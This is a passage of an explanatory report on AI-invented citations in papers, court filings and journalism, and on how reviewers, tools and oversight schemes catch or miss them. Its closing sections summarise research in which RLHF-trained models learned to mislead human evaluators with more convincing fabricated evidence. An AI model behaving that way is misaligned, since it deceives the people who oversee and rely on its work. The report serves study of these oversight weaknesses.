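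Zhao and colleagues' count may be too low. Their method accepts real titles with invented authors, which they consider a fairly minor problem, but 17 of the 30 false references that *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed in computing education had real titles. (That survey searched specifically for wrong authors, so its share may be unusually high.) Zhao and colleagues' software also had to skip the 18.2% of references that gave no title, and it works less well for heavily mathematical papers and small specialist journals. The count also excludes real sources that don't support the claim they are cited for, which Zhao and colleagues think are more common than invented ones.

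### What moderators and reviewers let through

To calculate what share of false references gets through, researchers need to know how many were stopped as well as how many were published. Zhao and colleagues had unusual access to 30,981 papers that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, about 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts most submissions, and the team estimates that 78.8% of invented references got past its moderators.

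Moderators stopped the other 21.2% of invented references without trying to, by rejecting whole papers, often for other reasons. They don't systematically check reference lists or review papers in full, and may not look at a submission at all unless its title or abstract seems odd or software flags something, such as an unusual bibliography. Judging by the rates, the rejected papers contained only about 5% of all references, so moderators stopped invented references roughly four times as often as references in general.

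To study peer review, Zhao and colleagues tracked 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 had been published in journals, and the team could get the published version of 2,241 from PubMed Central. They compared the two reference lists for each paper and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints were still in the published articles.

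This is the closest figure to a miss rate for peer review, but it could be too low or too high. Authors may have removed some of the 14.7% that disappeared without prompting from reviewers, because they found the mistake themselves or cut the paragraph for another reason. But the sample includes only published papers, so it leaves out cases where a reviewer spotted an invented reference and the editor rejected the paper.

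In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, an interview for a Chinese business newspaper, Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told Lin (2026) that the journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated references, even after accepting them. Authors can still send a rejected paper, with the same references, to another journal.

The 78.8% and 85.3% figures can't be multiplied to conclude that 67% of invented references pass both stages, because they come from different servers. The moderation figure is for arXiv, which mostly handles physics, mathematics and computing, and the publication figure is for biology papers from bioRxiv, which has its own screening. Nobody has followed one set of invented references through both stages.

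A journal's standing is a poor guide to whether its references are real, except at the extremes. In PubMed Central, journals in the top tenth for citation impact had markedly lower rates of invented references, and those in the bottom tenth had markedly higher rates. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

Editors can catch an invented reference that a careful author has missed. Topaz told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that such a case led to the *Lancet* audit. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that chatbots make things up, had checked all the citations. The journal's editor still queried one, and the chatbot had indeed added a reference to a paper that didn't exist. Corrections are rare after publication. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

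### A few false references in many papers

Some papers contain many invented references. Topaz described a 2025 article in a cancer journal in which 18 of the 30 references the team could check were invented. But Zhao and colleagues found that such papers explain little of the increase, which makes the problem harder for reviewers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points.

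SSRN is a partial exception, at 7.4 and 2.0 points, so heavily contaminated papers do contribute to the problem there. Elsewhere, the most likely explanation is that authors ask a chatbot for references, get a mix of real and invented ones, and paste some in without looking them up.

Ansari reports the same pattern at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Of the 53 papers with invented citations, 49 had only one or two. The other four had between four and 13 each, and together accounted for 25 to 31 of the 100 invented citations.

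A single fake among 40 real references is hard to notice, because a reviewer who looks up two or three entries will probably pick real ones. A reviewer will find a fake much sooner in a list that has many, like the one Waite checked.

Knowing the field may help reviewers less than expected, because invented references often name well-known researchers. Zhao and colleagues linked some of the names in invented references on arXiv to real researchers, who had published 68.8% more papers than researchers named in comparable real references. Ansari suggests that reviewers stop checking when they see a familiar name. That is plausible, but Ansari analysed the citations and didn't observe reviewers.

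Papers by one author or a small team had more invented references than papers by large teams. A large team has more people who might recognise a mistake before the paper reaches a reviewer. Small teams may also rely on chatbots more, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Audits of single conferences

Several other groups have audited papers from particular conferences, which yield few enough suspicious references for people to check by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28% of the total) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%).

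| Audit | Papers | Papers affected | What counts as affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | 295 (1.7%) | At least one invented reference |
| Ansari | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | 53 (1.1%) | At least one invented reference |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | About 5% | At least two likely invented references |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 5,225 in computing education, 2021–2026 | 14 (0.3%) | At least one reference with provably false details |

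The audits differ too much to rank the conferences by these percentages. Sakai and colleagues looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or their own group of conferences, and stopped checking a paper after finding one fake. They found 295 papers with at least one invented reference, but how many those papers contain in total is unknown. *Testing Our Foundations* covers several years before chatbots were common, but all its confirmed cases date from 2025 or 2026. At that field's largest conference, false references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

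The two NeurIPS results depend heavily on the method. Ansari used a list of 100 references from the detection company GPTZero, whose staff had checked each flagged citation. Russinovich and colleagues used their own software and found at least two likely fakes in about one paper in 20, which would be around 260 papers and more than 500 references. Either GPTZero missed most of the invented references or the other software raises many false alarms. Checking a sample of the disputed references by hand could show which.

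False alarms were common in the audit by Sakai and colleagues. When their software flagged just one reference in a paper, that paper contained a fake only about 5% of the time. The figure was 61% for papers with four flagged references, and all ten papers with nine or more contained a fake. Errors in reading a PDF tend to produce one stray flag, so several flags in the same paper are much better evidence of a fake.

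Sakai and colleagues also found some evidence that reviewers stop a few of these papers. At ACL 2025, 30% of publicly posted submissions had at least one flagged reference, compared with 18% of published papers. At EMNLP 2025, the figures were 24% and 19%. But authors posted fewer than a fifth of all submissions publicly, and most flags were false alarms. Reviewers may also have rejected weak papers that happened to have messy reference lists.

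At NeurIPS, two invented citations got past every reviewer despite obvious faults. One listed the author as "Firstname Lastname" and included a note that the web address would follow. Anyone who looked at the reference list could have spotted this without a search or any knowledge of AI, so probably no reviewer looked at it.

All these rates describe papers written in 2025 or earlier. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 458 in 2025 to one in 277 in early 2026. But biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, by Topaz's estimate, so the early 2026 papers also reflect the chatbots of 2025. By late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If newer chatbots do invent far fewer references, fewer will appear in papers,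 but the share that gets past reviewers won't necessarily fall, because it depends on whether reviewers check references.

### Why reviewers leave the references alone

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 people who review for leading computing conferences and surveyed another 203. They asked mainly about whether a cited source supports the claim, not whether it exists. The answers still help explain how false references pass peer review, since a reviewer who never opens a source is unlikely to discover that it doesn't exist.

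Time was the most common obstacle, named by 178 of the 203. The average paper at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, had about 15 references in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. At five minutes each, just confirming that 80 references exist would take a reviewer, who is generally unpaid, nearly seven hours. If 0.39% of references are invented, as on arXiv in August 2025, the reviewer would find about one fake for every 21 hours of checking.

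The people interviewed also thought that other things mattered more than checking references. One would overlook flaws in the discussion of earlier work if the idea was new. Another saw checking the literature as "primarily the author's responsibility". A third said that perhaps three to five citations in a hundred were really important to a paper. Reviewers looked at those, typically the closest rival studies or the source of a method, and paid less attention to background references. An author who asks a chatbot for a few more citations to fill out an introduction is therefore adding them where reviewers look least, though nobody seems to have measured where in a paper invented citations usually appear.

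Official guidance gives reviewers little encouragement to check citations. Fang and colleagues read the 2026 reviewer instructions of six conferences. Only those of ICLR, an AI conference, explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up cited work, and none specified how many citations to check or which ones. Of the 188 survey respondents who read such instructions, 95 said they had never seen citation checking mentioned, and only 14 had seen detailed advice on it.

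Most of the reviewers interviewed trusted citations until they noticed a problem. One said finding a mistake would change their view of the whole paper, and some had become more wary since AI-generated references started appearing. Becoming suspicious after finding a fake is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the first one.

Only about 3% of the researchers Fang and colleagues invited completed the survey properly, and they may care more about citations than most researchers do. All of them worked in computing. Medical journals have professional editors, and some, including *The Lancet*, use software to check new submissions for unverifiable references.

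### Whether other fields do worse

Zhao and colleagues argue that science is close to the best case for catching invented sources, because it has large indexes, strong habits of citation and several rounds of review. Invented references get through anyway, so they conclude that government reports, court filings, medical notes and journalism probably contain more such errors and correct fewer of them. They didn't measure any of those fields.

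The part about detection is fairly convincing. A machine can look up a journal article far more easily than it can check an unnamed official in a news story or a claim in a policy memo, and no index exists for most of what a newspaper prints. An audit like this one would be impossible for the Margaux Blanchard articles because their false sources were people.

The part about how common the errors are is weaker. A newspaper article may cite three sources where a scientific paper cites 50, so there are fewer chances to include a fake. Courts have case databases, and an opposing lawyer can gain a lot by finding an invented case, while a peer reviewer gains almost nothing by finding an invented article. Science has better checking tools than these fields, but until recently moderators and reviewers hardly used them on reference lists. The 85.3% may reflect how rarely anyone checked more than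 how hard the fakes were to find.

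## Tools and procedures that help people check

### Checking a few references

A peer reviewer is unlikely to spend seven hours looking up 80 references but could easily look up five. How much this achieves depends on how many of the references are false. Suppose a list of 50 contains three false references, and the reviewer picks five at random. The chance that all five are real is

47/50 × 46/49 × 45/48 × 44/47 × 43/46 ≈ 0.72,

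so the reviewer finds at least one false reference about 28% of the time. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

| False references | References checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 3 of 50 | 5 | 28% |
| 3 of 50 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 of 50 | 31 | 95% |
| 12 of 14 | 2 | 99% |

The bottom row is the list that Waite, the hospital librarian, checked. Looking up almost any two of its references would have exposed the problem. The other rows are more typical, because most affected papers contain only a few false references.

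A clean spot check is therefore weak evidence that a list has no false references. If half of all such lists contain three false references and the other half contain none, checking five references and finding them all real lowers the chance that the list contains false ones only from 50% to 42%. The table also assumes that the reviewer recognises every false reference they look up. If they recognise only 80% of them, the 28% chance of finding at least one falls to about 22%.

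Spot checks work much better when errors run through a whole text. In most of the student Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education's staff reviewed, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, so an editor who opened two sources would usually have found the problem. Spot checks also work better on people who write often. If a lawyer files five briefs, each with three false citations among 50, a clerk who checks five citations in each has about an 80% chance of finding at least one false one.

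### What to show the checker

People can check more items if each check is quick, but a quick check may miss more errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, measured this trade-off. They recruited 162 Americans online to check information that an AI model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Participants judged five answers for each article, such as where the reported study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had told the model to write plausible wrong answers because its original ones were all accurate.

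One group of 54 people could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that ordinary search software had picked because their words best matched the answer. The third group saw an AI model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
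| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be chance, so the explanations may look like a bargain. But the people who saw them accepted far too many answers. The last two rows follow from the published averages. Let *r* be the share of right answers that a group accepted and *w* the share of wrong answers it accepted. Then

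acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*).

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

*w* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers each group judged were wrong. The result fits the paper's chart of accuracy on wrong answers, where the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups and the widest gap was between the explanation and passage groups. The smaller difference between the passage and full-article groups is less certain.

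This is hard to see in the overall accuracy because most of the answers were right. Somebody who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. In every 100 judgements, the full-article group accepted about eight wrong answers and rejected six right ones, while the explanation group accepted 18 wrong answers and rejected one right one. The two groups made a similar number of errors, but accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rechecking a right one.

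Accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rare. If people behaved the same way when only 1% of the answers were wrong, the explanation group, which missed the most errors, would be right about 97.5% of the time, compared with 91% for the full-article group and 84% for the passages group.

The explanations did not even make it quicker to find errors. By a rough estimate, each error took about 3.5 minutes to find with either the full article or the explanations, and about 2.3 minutes with the passages. The estimate divides the time per judgement by the share of all answers that a group correctly rejected, and it is rough because the times leave out incorrect judgements. Still, it shows why a tool's speed per item is a poor measure of its value.

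The explanations may have been unusually misleading. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer. Despite this instruction, it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. A model that looked for errors, or gave the case for and against each answer, might do less harm. Still, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites an earlier study with a similar result. In that study, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

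Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had not opened the supporting material, and replaced participants who had failed to open it for two or more articles. The results therefore measure how well people check once they look at the evidence, not how many would look at it in ordinary work, where many people never click on a source.

Passages also have limits. The type of material made no clear difference to accuracy for short answers, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people were most accurate with the full article, although its advantage over passages could be due to chance. A few paragraphs may leave out something needed to judge a summary. The participants were members of the public reading popular science. A law clerk checking a long judgment would need more than 33 seconds and might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation.

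### Highlights and warnings

Software can also mark the parts of a text that are most likely to be wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an early test of this at the consulting firm Accenture. The 140 participants (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*) were research staff who had 70 hours to write two company summaries, using as much or as little ChatGPT text as they liked. Some saw possible errors in orange and a list of omissions in blue. Others also saw purple highlights on text that was probably correct, and a control group saw no highlights.

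In one summary, the control group missed 31% more errors than the groups with highlights, and in the other it missed 10% more. The effect on omissions was larger. People found 17% of them without help, 54% when errors and omissions were marked, and 48% when the purple highlights were added. A text doesn't show what is missing from it, which may be why a list of omissions helped so much. The purple highlights made people take 43% longer on one summary and 61% longer on the other, while marking only errors and omissions made no clear difference to the time.

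This is close to a best case, because people helped to place the highlights and the researchers knew where the errors were. A real tool would miss some errors, and readers might then trust whatever it left unmarked. The most useful figure for anyone thinking of buying such a tool would be how many unmarked errors each group caught. The researchers planted some, but the article doesn't report that figure separately.

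Participants who saw highlights were no more likely to say they knew what kinds of error to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that Renée Gosline of MIT, who worked on the experiment, takes this as a sign of overconfidence. It could also mean that people corrected the marked passages without learning anything they could use elsewhere.

A later experiment used a model's own uncertainty to decide what to mark, and the results were much worse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions, half of which an AI model had answered wrongly. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

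None of the uncertainty displays made people more accurate. Participants were right 66% of the time when no uncertainty was shown and 62% to 65% of the time when it was. Those who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67%. Those who saw a score for each step clicked on links about 43% less than the control group and searched the web about 28% less. They may have felt that the diagram made further checking unnecessary.

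The model, GPT-4o mini, is old. Villavicencio and colleagues also note that models are often overconfident when wrong. If a model has high confidence in an invented date, it will leave the date unmarked. A tool that compares the text with an outside source is more likely to catch the error.

General warnings are easier to add than highlights but less effective. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and then showed them a diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their own. Students changed their minds 15.9% of the time when they saw the standard warning and 15.3% of the time when they didn't. They were already reluctant to take the advice, so a warning couldn't make them much more cautious. It might help people who trust chatbots too much more than it helped these students.

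In two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings reduced AI's effect on political attitudes and beliefs by 48%. But readers can become more sceptical without getting better at telling false claims from true ones.

A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids it covers. The more reliable aids made checking easier, for example by giving sources. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail also looked promising. A clerk who is warned that a chatbot often gets page numbers wrong at least knows what to look up.

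### Automatic citation checkers

An automatic checker can look up every citation, which avoids the main weakness of spot checks. Liu and colleagues, who measured how often ChatGPT models invent legal cases, also built LePhantomCite, a test for such checkers that contains 1,300 short excerpts. The researchers took 1,000 of them from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and put errors into half. The other 300 are statements by AI models about what real cases decided, and the researchers checked these statements by hand.

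Each model had to find the false parts of 390 excerpts that the researchers had set aside for testing. It could search the web and CourtListener, the free case database, and had up to 30 steps for each excerpt. The table shows the hit rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic:

| Type of error | What is wrong | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No case has this volume and page | 100% | 93.5% |
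| Mismatched name | The name belongs to a different case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | The case is right but the cited page is not | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | A word or two of the quotation has changed | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database search can settle the first two types, but a checker needs the text of the decision for the other three. Wrong pages were hardest to catch, partly because about a fifth of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

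Across all types, GPT-5 had a hit rate of 84.4%, which computer scientists call recall. Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of alarms that are right:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Solving for precision gives

*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 0.55 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41.

For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 caught 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, so about 59% of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 63 of every 100 errors and raised about 20 false alarms, for an F1 score of 68.8%. The two models ran in different software, so the comparison isn't purely between models.

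False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary briefs, because about a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, far more than in most filings. If the test excerpts have the same error rate as the whole collection, GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms for every 100 correct citations and Claude about six. These estimates are rough because one citation can produce several alarms.

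Suppose a brief has 100 citations and one is false. If a clerk takes five minutes to check each citation or alarm, the average cost of finding the error is:

| Method | Checks per brief | Chance of catching the error | Clerk's time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every citation by hand | 100 | 100% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Check GPT-5's alarms | About 40 | 84% | About 4 hours |
| Check Claude's alarms | About 7 | 63% | Just under an hour |

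Checking what Claude flags is the best use of a clerk's time, but Claude misses more than a third of the errors. A lawyer who could face sanctions might prefer GPT-5 or a full check. A court that now checks almost nothing would gain a lot from either model. Newer models may miss fewer errors and make better use of the clerk's time.

Many false alarms involved correct citations that were missing from the CourtListener database. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, while GPT-5, which often searched elsewhere, flagged 25%.

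The models also made mistakes that a patient person could avoid. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes because it had repeated a search that had already failed. But it also found more than ten real errors, unrelated to AI, in the original briefs, including a case cited to volume 216 instead of volume 276.

LePhantomCite is artificial in several ways. For instance, its misquotations replace a word or two with synonyms, which may be harder to spot than a quotation a chatbot made up entirely. Its excerpts are also short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations over 193 pages. A model that has trouble with a paragraph would probably do worse on a brief that long.

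Checking is much easier when the software already has the right source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether each decision supported, contradicted or did not address a claim. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. Its score may be inflated because the researchers had used it to pick out example claims when they built the test. But five of the other six models scored at least 90%.

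Even with the source, the models passed an average of 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address, compared with 4.3% of those it contradicted. Some of these mistakes came from legal knowledge that was not in the decision. For example, when a decision cited a traffic law only by number, models accepted a claim that the case was about leaving the scene of an accident. The claim described the law correctly, but the decision did not include that description. A clerk might reasonably accept the claim too, so the test may be too strict here.

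These results suggest that software should check whether every source exists and people should look up the references it flags. Suppose three of 50 references are false, and the software flags 90% of false references and 10% of genuine ones. On average, it would flag seven or eight references, and a person who looked them up would find 2.7 of the three false ones. Looking up the same number at random would find about 0.4. The person could use the time saved to read a few sources and see whether they support the claims.

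### Making the writer do the work

A clerk may need several minutes to clear a false alarm, but the person who wrote the brief can clear it much faster if they have the case open. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents when people file them, or earlier. If filers saw the alarms first, they could correct invented cases and supply copies of real ones before a clerk or an opponent spent time on them. Forty false alarms for every 100 correct citations would infuriate honest filers, but they might tolerate six, and a screen that only checked whether cases exist could probably produce even fewer.

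A simpler rule is to attach every source, as Judge Wingate's staff must now do with the cases they cite. This takes little effort for someone who has read the cases and much more for someone who hasn't, so an attached case is evidence that the writer read it. A reader can also spot a missing attachment at a glance, without having to search for the case to find out whether it exists.

A chatbot can write the attachment too, as in *Mata*, so a link to a court's website or a public database is safer. The reader still has to open some of the links, but that takes seconds.

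Attaching a source shows that it exists, but a reader given a 40-page judgment still has to find the relevant sentence. Writers can make this easier by giving the exact page or passage. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (2024), a case that Liu and colleagues cite, a federal court in Ohio warned that it would disregard case citations that lacked page references. Wiki Education goes further by requiring students to quote the passage behind each claim in a flagged article.

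By the earlier estimate, a teacher would need 37.5 hours to find out whether all 450 sources in a class's 30 essays exist. If the students supplied a passage from each source and the teacher judged each passage in 33 seconds, as participants in the CSIRO experiment did, reading all 450 would take about four hours. A real class would take longer, because scholarly passages are harder than the popular science used in the experiment. Each student would need perhaps 75 minutes to find the passages, or less if they had already read the sources.

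The passages in the experiment came from the real articles, but a student can invent one, as some of the engineering students at Sydney did. The teacher therefore has to search for at least a few of the passages in the sources, or have software do it. A student can also quote a real sentence and leave out the next one, which contradicts it. Teachers may also reject sound claims, as the passages group tended to do with right answers. If teachers rejected 16% of sound claims, a student with 15 of them would have to defend two or three on average, so teachers should ask the student about a rejected claim before deducting marks.

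Teachers and editors can also question the writer in person. Ten minutes with each of 30 students takes five hours, about as long as reading all their passages. A student who has read a paper can usually say what the researchers did and why it mattered to the essay, even if a chatbot helped with the wording. A student who hasn't read it may struggle. But a chatbot can summarise an invented paper as fluently as a real one, so a well-prepared student could describe a study that never took place. Nervous students may also answer badly about work they did themselves.

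Editors helped expose Margaux Blanchard by asking questions, but a real journalist who trusts a chatbot's quotation could answer every question sincerely and still be wrong. To catch that error, the editor needs to check the quotation against the recording or the original text.

All these rules take up honest writers' time, and this burdens some more than others. If a court required official page references from everyone, it would penalise people who have no lawyer and no subscription to the paid databases. It could accept a link to any public copy and a quotation instead, which would give the clerk enough to search for.

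## Oversight schemes that rely on people to check

AI developers also rely on checkers. They train chatbots partly on people's judgments of the answers, and many of these people aren't specialists in the subjects they judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they can't fully judge unaided. Many of these methods assume that judging work is easier than producing it.

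Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, stated the assumption in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022): "Evaluation is easier than generation". Leike hoped that AI systems could do most of the research on making AI safe while people focused on judging that research. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike calls this assumption about evaluation a common theme of scalable oversight.

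### The case for easy checking

Leike's most formal example comes from computer science. Suppose a puzzle has 100 yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions they must meet. Anyone can check a proposed solution against the list in a few minutes, but finding one could require trying about 10³⁰ combinations. Most computer scientists believe that many such problems can't be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

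Everyday examples are just as persuasive. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and people can compare phones they couldn't build. Companies spend far less time judging their employees than the employees spend working.

Leike argues that checking work is easier than producing it even in academic research, which is a harder case. He estimates that a paper for the AI conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

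The two committees' agreement is less impressive than it looks, because committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on about 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since reviewers who all skip the reference list will all miss any invented citations in it. Reviewers at the 2025 conference missed 100 of them.

Leike also responds to people who think safety research is too hard to evaluate. If they were right, human researchers would be stuck too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This is a fair point, but human researchers don't produce thousands of plausible failures a day, as AI systems might.

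Leike's essay also lists exceptions, where checking is hard. Buyers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what the label claims without expensive lab equipment, so low-quality products often flood the market. If a program might be dangerous to run, writing a new one could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Leike also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than work that is merely flawed.

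### Where checking is easy and where it isn't

Checking that a cited study exists fits the principle that work is easier to check than to produce. A study can take years to carry out, and a reader can often confirm in minutes that a journal published it. But the principle compares checking with producing good work, and a checker's workload depends on how fast doubtful items arrive. A chatbot can invent a reference in about a second, hundreds of times faster than anyone can look it up.

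A solution proves that a puzzle can be solved, but there may be no short proof that one can't. Librarians have the same problem when they search for invented sources, because failing to find a source doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, comes close to the ideal. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program checks each step. Readers don't have to follow the argument or trust its author, so an AI's proof can be any length. But they still have to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. If the author's definition wrongly counts 9 as a prime number, the program may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

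No program can check most prose this way. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which concerns training AI on tasks that have no exact check, argues that judging an answer is generally easier than producing one because the judge doesn't have to search through a vast number of possibilities. It also acknowledges that a judge's opinion on such tasks is only approximate. Choosing the outputs the judge prefers raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is correct.

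In practice, evaluators often have to search, for instance for the passage that supports a claim. They may have nothing to search if a news story quotes an unnamed official.

Long syntheses are even harder to check. If an AI writes a 20-page review of treatments for back pain, a checker could confirm every sentence against its source and still not notice that the review leaves out the largest trial. As with a legal draft, finding the omission would mean redoing much of the research, so judging the review would take nearly as much work as writing it. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes the related point that some parts of safety research seem easier to evaluate than others.

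### Training on human ratings

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate answers or choose between pairs of them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently overlook some kind of error, the reward model will tend not to penalize it.

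Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers, 60% of fluent wrong answers and 30% of clumsy wrong ones. If a chatbot trained on their approval can't answer a question correctly, switching from a clumsy wrong answer to a fluent one doubles its expected reward. Learning the correct answer would increase the reward further, but may be far harder. Approval can therefore rise substantially with no gain in accuracy.

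*A minimal viable product for alignment* is a forum post about an earlier version of this research plan. One commenter objected that rewarding work that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards fooling the reviewer. Another replied that it was very unclear how big this problem would be.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could check a model's work on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

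The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, the researchers tried one reward model based on chatbot users' general preferences and another based on evaluations of similar answers. For the programming tasks, they rewarded the model when its code passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
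|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgments, before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgments, after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the outputs' correctness. For programs, the approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the rate of mistaken judgments by 14.4. Approving more correct programs would have lowered the rate of mistaken judgments, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

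The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly more time on programs afterwards. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence. Before training, some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Training made the fabrications more convincing instead of removing them, which should worry teachers and editors. One evaluator cited the trained model's invented statistics as a reason for agreeing with a wrong answer.

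Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for being correct. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused much of the problem. But the models were small and are now very old, and three minutes is a harsh limit. The result shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how strong the effect is in a current chatbot.

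More recent work has found other weaknesses in human ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in one human feedback dataset. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers did not report how much their raters agreed.

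These findings are less worrying than they first appear, because random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, although a shared liking for fluent mistakes does not. But Wu also shows how developers could fail to notice bad ratings. When the experiment corrupted half of the choices, picking the answers that the reward model scored highest worked no better than picking at random. This is expected, because reversing half of all two-way choices leaves no information in them. The reward model's scores still kept rising, so a developer who watched only the scores would have thought the method was working.

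### AI critiques and smaller tasks

Another AI might point out errors that people can't find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. The model caught substantially more planted bugs than paid contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from the AI's critique caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and made fewer false reports.

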